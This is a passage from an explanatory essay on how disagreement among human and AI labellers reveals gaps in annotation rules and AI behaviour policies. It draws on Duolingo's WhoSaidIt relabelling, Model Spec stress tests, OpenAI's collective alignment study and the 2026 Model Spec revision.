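*WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper compromise at Duolingo, the language-learning company. Duolingo wanted to label about 195,000 short texts by the kind of person who might say them, so that characters in its app would speak consistently. The original rules were broad, and experts in different languages had interpreted them differently. After revising the rules, the company couldn't afford to relabel everything. It had an AI model apply the new rules to part of the data, then selected about two texts where the model disagreed with the old label for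 every one where it agreed. One trained annotator per language relabelled the selected texts, and a senior expert checked some of the results.

The effect of the revision varied widely between languages. For labels of the speaker's gender, the kappa between old and new labels was above 0.9 in Japanese and Italian but below 0.1 in English and Chinese. A major cause was whether annotators guessed the speaker's gender from a partner's. Someone who says "My wife is smart" is not necessarily a man, and the new rules told annotators not to assume so. A single figure for all languages would have hidden which labels needed almost no correction and which needed redoing.

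These kappas come from a sample chosen for its disagreements, so they probably understate how reliable the old labels were across the full collection. Part of the change may also reflect the habits of the one person who relabelled each language. The sample was also less likely to include texts on which the AI model and the old annotators had made the same mistake. A team that relabels preference pairs this way should therefore also relabel a random sample of the pairs on which the AI model agrees with the old label.

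Duolingo uses the same written rules to instruct people and to prompt AI models, so an expert who changes a rule needs to edit only one document. But detailed rules didn't help the AI models with every label. When Gao and colleagues removed these rules from the prompts, three models became slightly better at recognising texts with serious themes, so more detail can make a subjective category harder to apply.

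### Finding gaps in policies for AI behaviour

AI developers can use the same method on the documents that describe how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's public Model Spec. The rules in these documents can conflict, as can the principles that Buyl and colleagues studied, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that the rules often have gaps too.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) used scenarios that force a model to choose between values, and identified those where AI models gave very different responses. The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. The rate at which all five violated it together was 5 to 13 times higher in scenarios with high disagreement. Some of these scenarios revealed direct conflicts between principles. In others, very different responses all complied, so the Spec gave no basis for choosing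 the best one.

This is good evidence that disagreement can help a developer find the weak parts of a policy. But a violation by every model doesn't prove that the policy is at fault, since the scenario may just be hard. The verdicts are also uncertain, since the three AI models that judged compliance agreed only moderately. They disagreed partly because they interpreted the wording of the Spec differently, which is useful to know because human labellers may find the same wording ambiguous.

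OpenAI has also tried this with the public. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to between 5 and 20 prompts and explained their choices. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements involved political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

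OpenAI used two methods to turn these gaps into proposed changes. In the first, an AI model looked for patterns, suggested new wording and tested whether the new wording brought the rankings closer to people's. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and an AI model checked whether participants' reasons supported them. The automated method could handle far more data, but the researcher noticed subtler concerns, such as indirect signs of suicidal intent.

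Some proposals only clarified a principle participants already seemed to share, while others would have changed one. OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and set some aside because of its principles or practical difficulties. A developer can therefore use a record of people's preferences to see where its policy is unpopular or unclear, but it still decides what to do about it. OpenAI didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals captured what they had meant, which would have been a valuable check.

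The 80% agreement may also partly reflect the training of the AI model that applied the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had learned from data about human preferences. That training could have helped it match people's choices even where the Spec was vague. The study also concentrated on preferences that participants shared, so it left open what to do when they disagreed with one another.

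### When to leave the rule out

Disagreement among labellers doesn't always call for more rules. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and harm minimisation. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) and *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) both report that the update removed much of the detailed style guidance. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

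The new Spec keeps firm safety boundaries and adds guidance on how to use context, so it isn't a general retreat from rules. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* had described the Spec as a mixture of values and explicit rules, with a process for changing individual parts after feedback. The update also concerns how models behave, so it doesn't imply that labellers need fewer instructions.

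Still, style is a sensible place to cut. Labellers often split over it, and consistency matters less there than it does for refusals.

When the guidelines have no rule on something, such as length, individual labellers or an AI judge must still choose between the answers, and their habits can become the assistant's default style. A team that relies on judgement should therefore keep recording how people disagree about style, even if it never intends to write a rule about it.

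Teaching judgement also takes good examples. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator on AI, objects in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new examples have answers that several considerations already make obvious, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in hard cases. Disagreement records can supply better examples. Careful people disagreed about the 108-word biography, and the reviewer's reason explains how to decide the next case that no rule covers.
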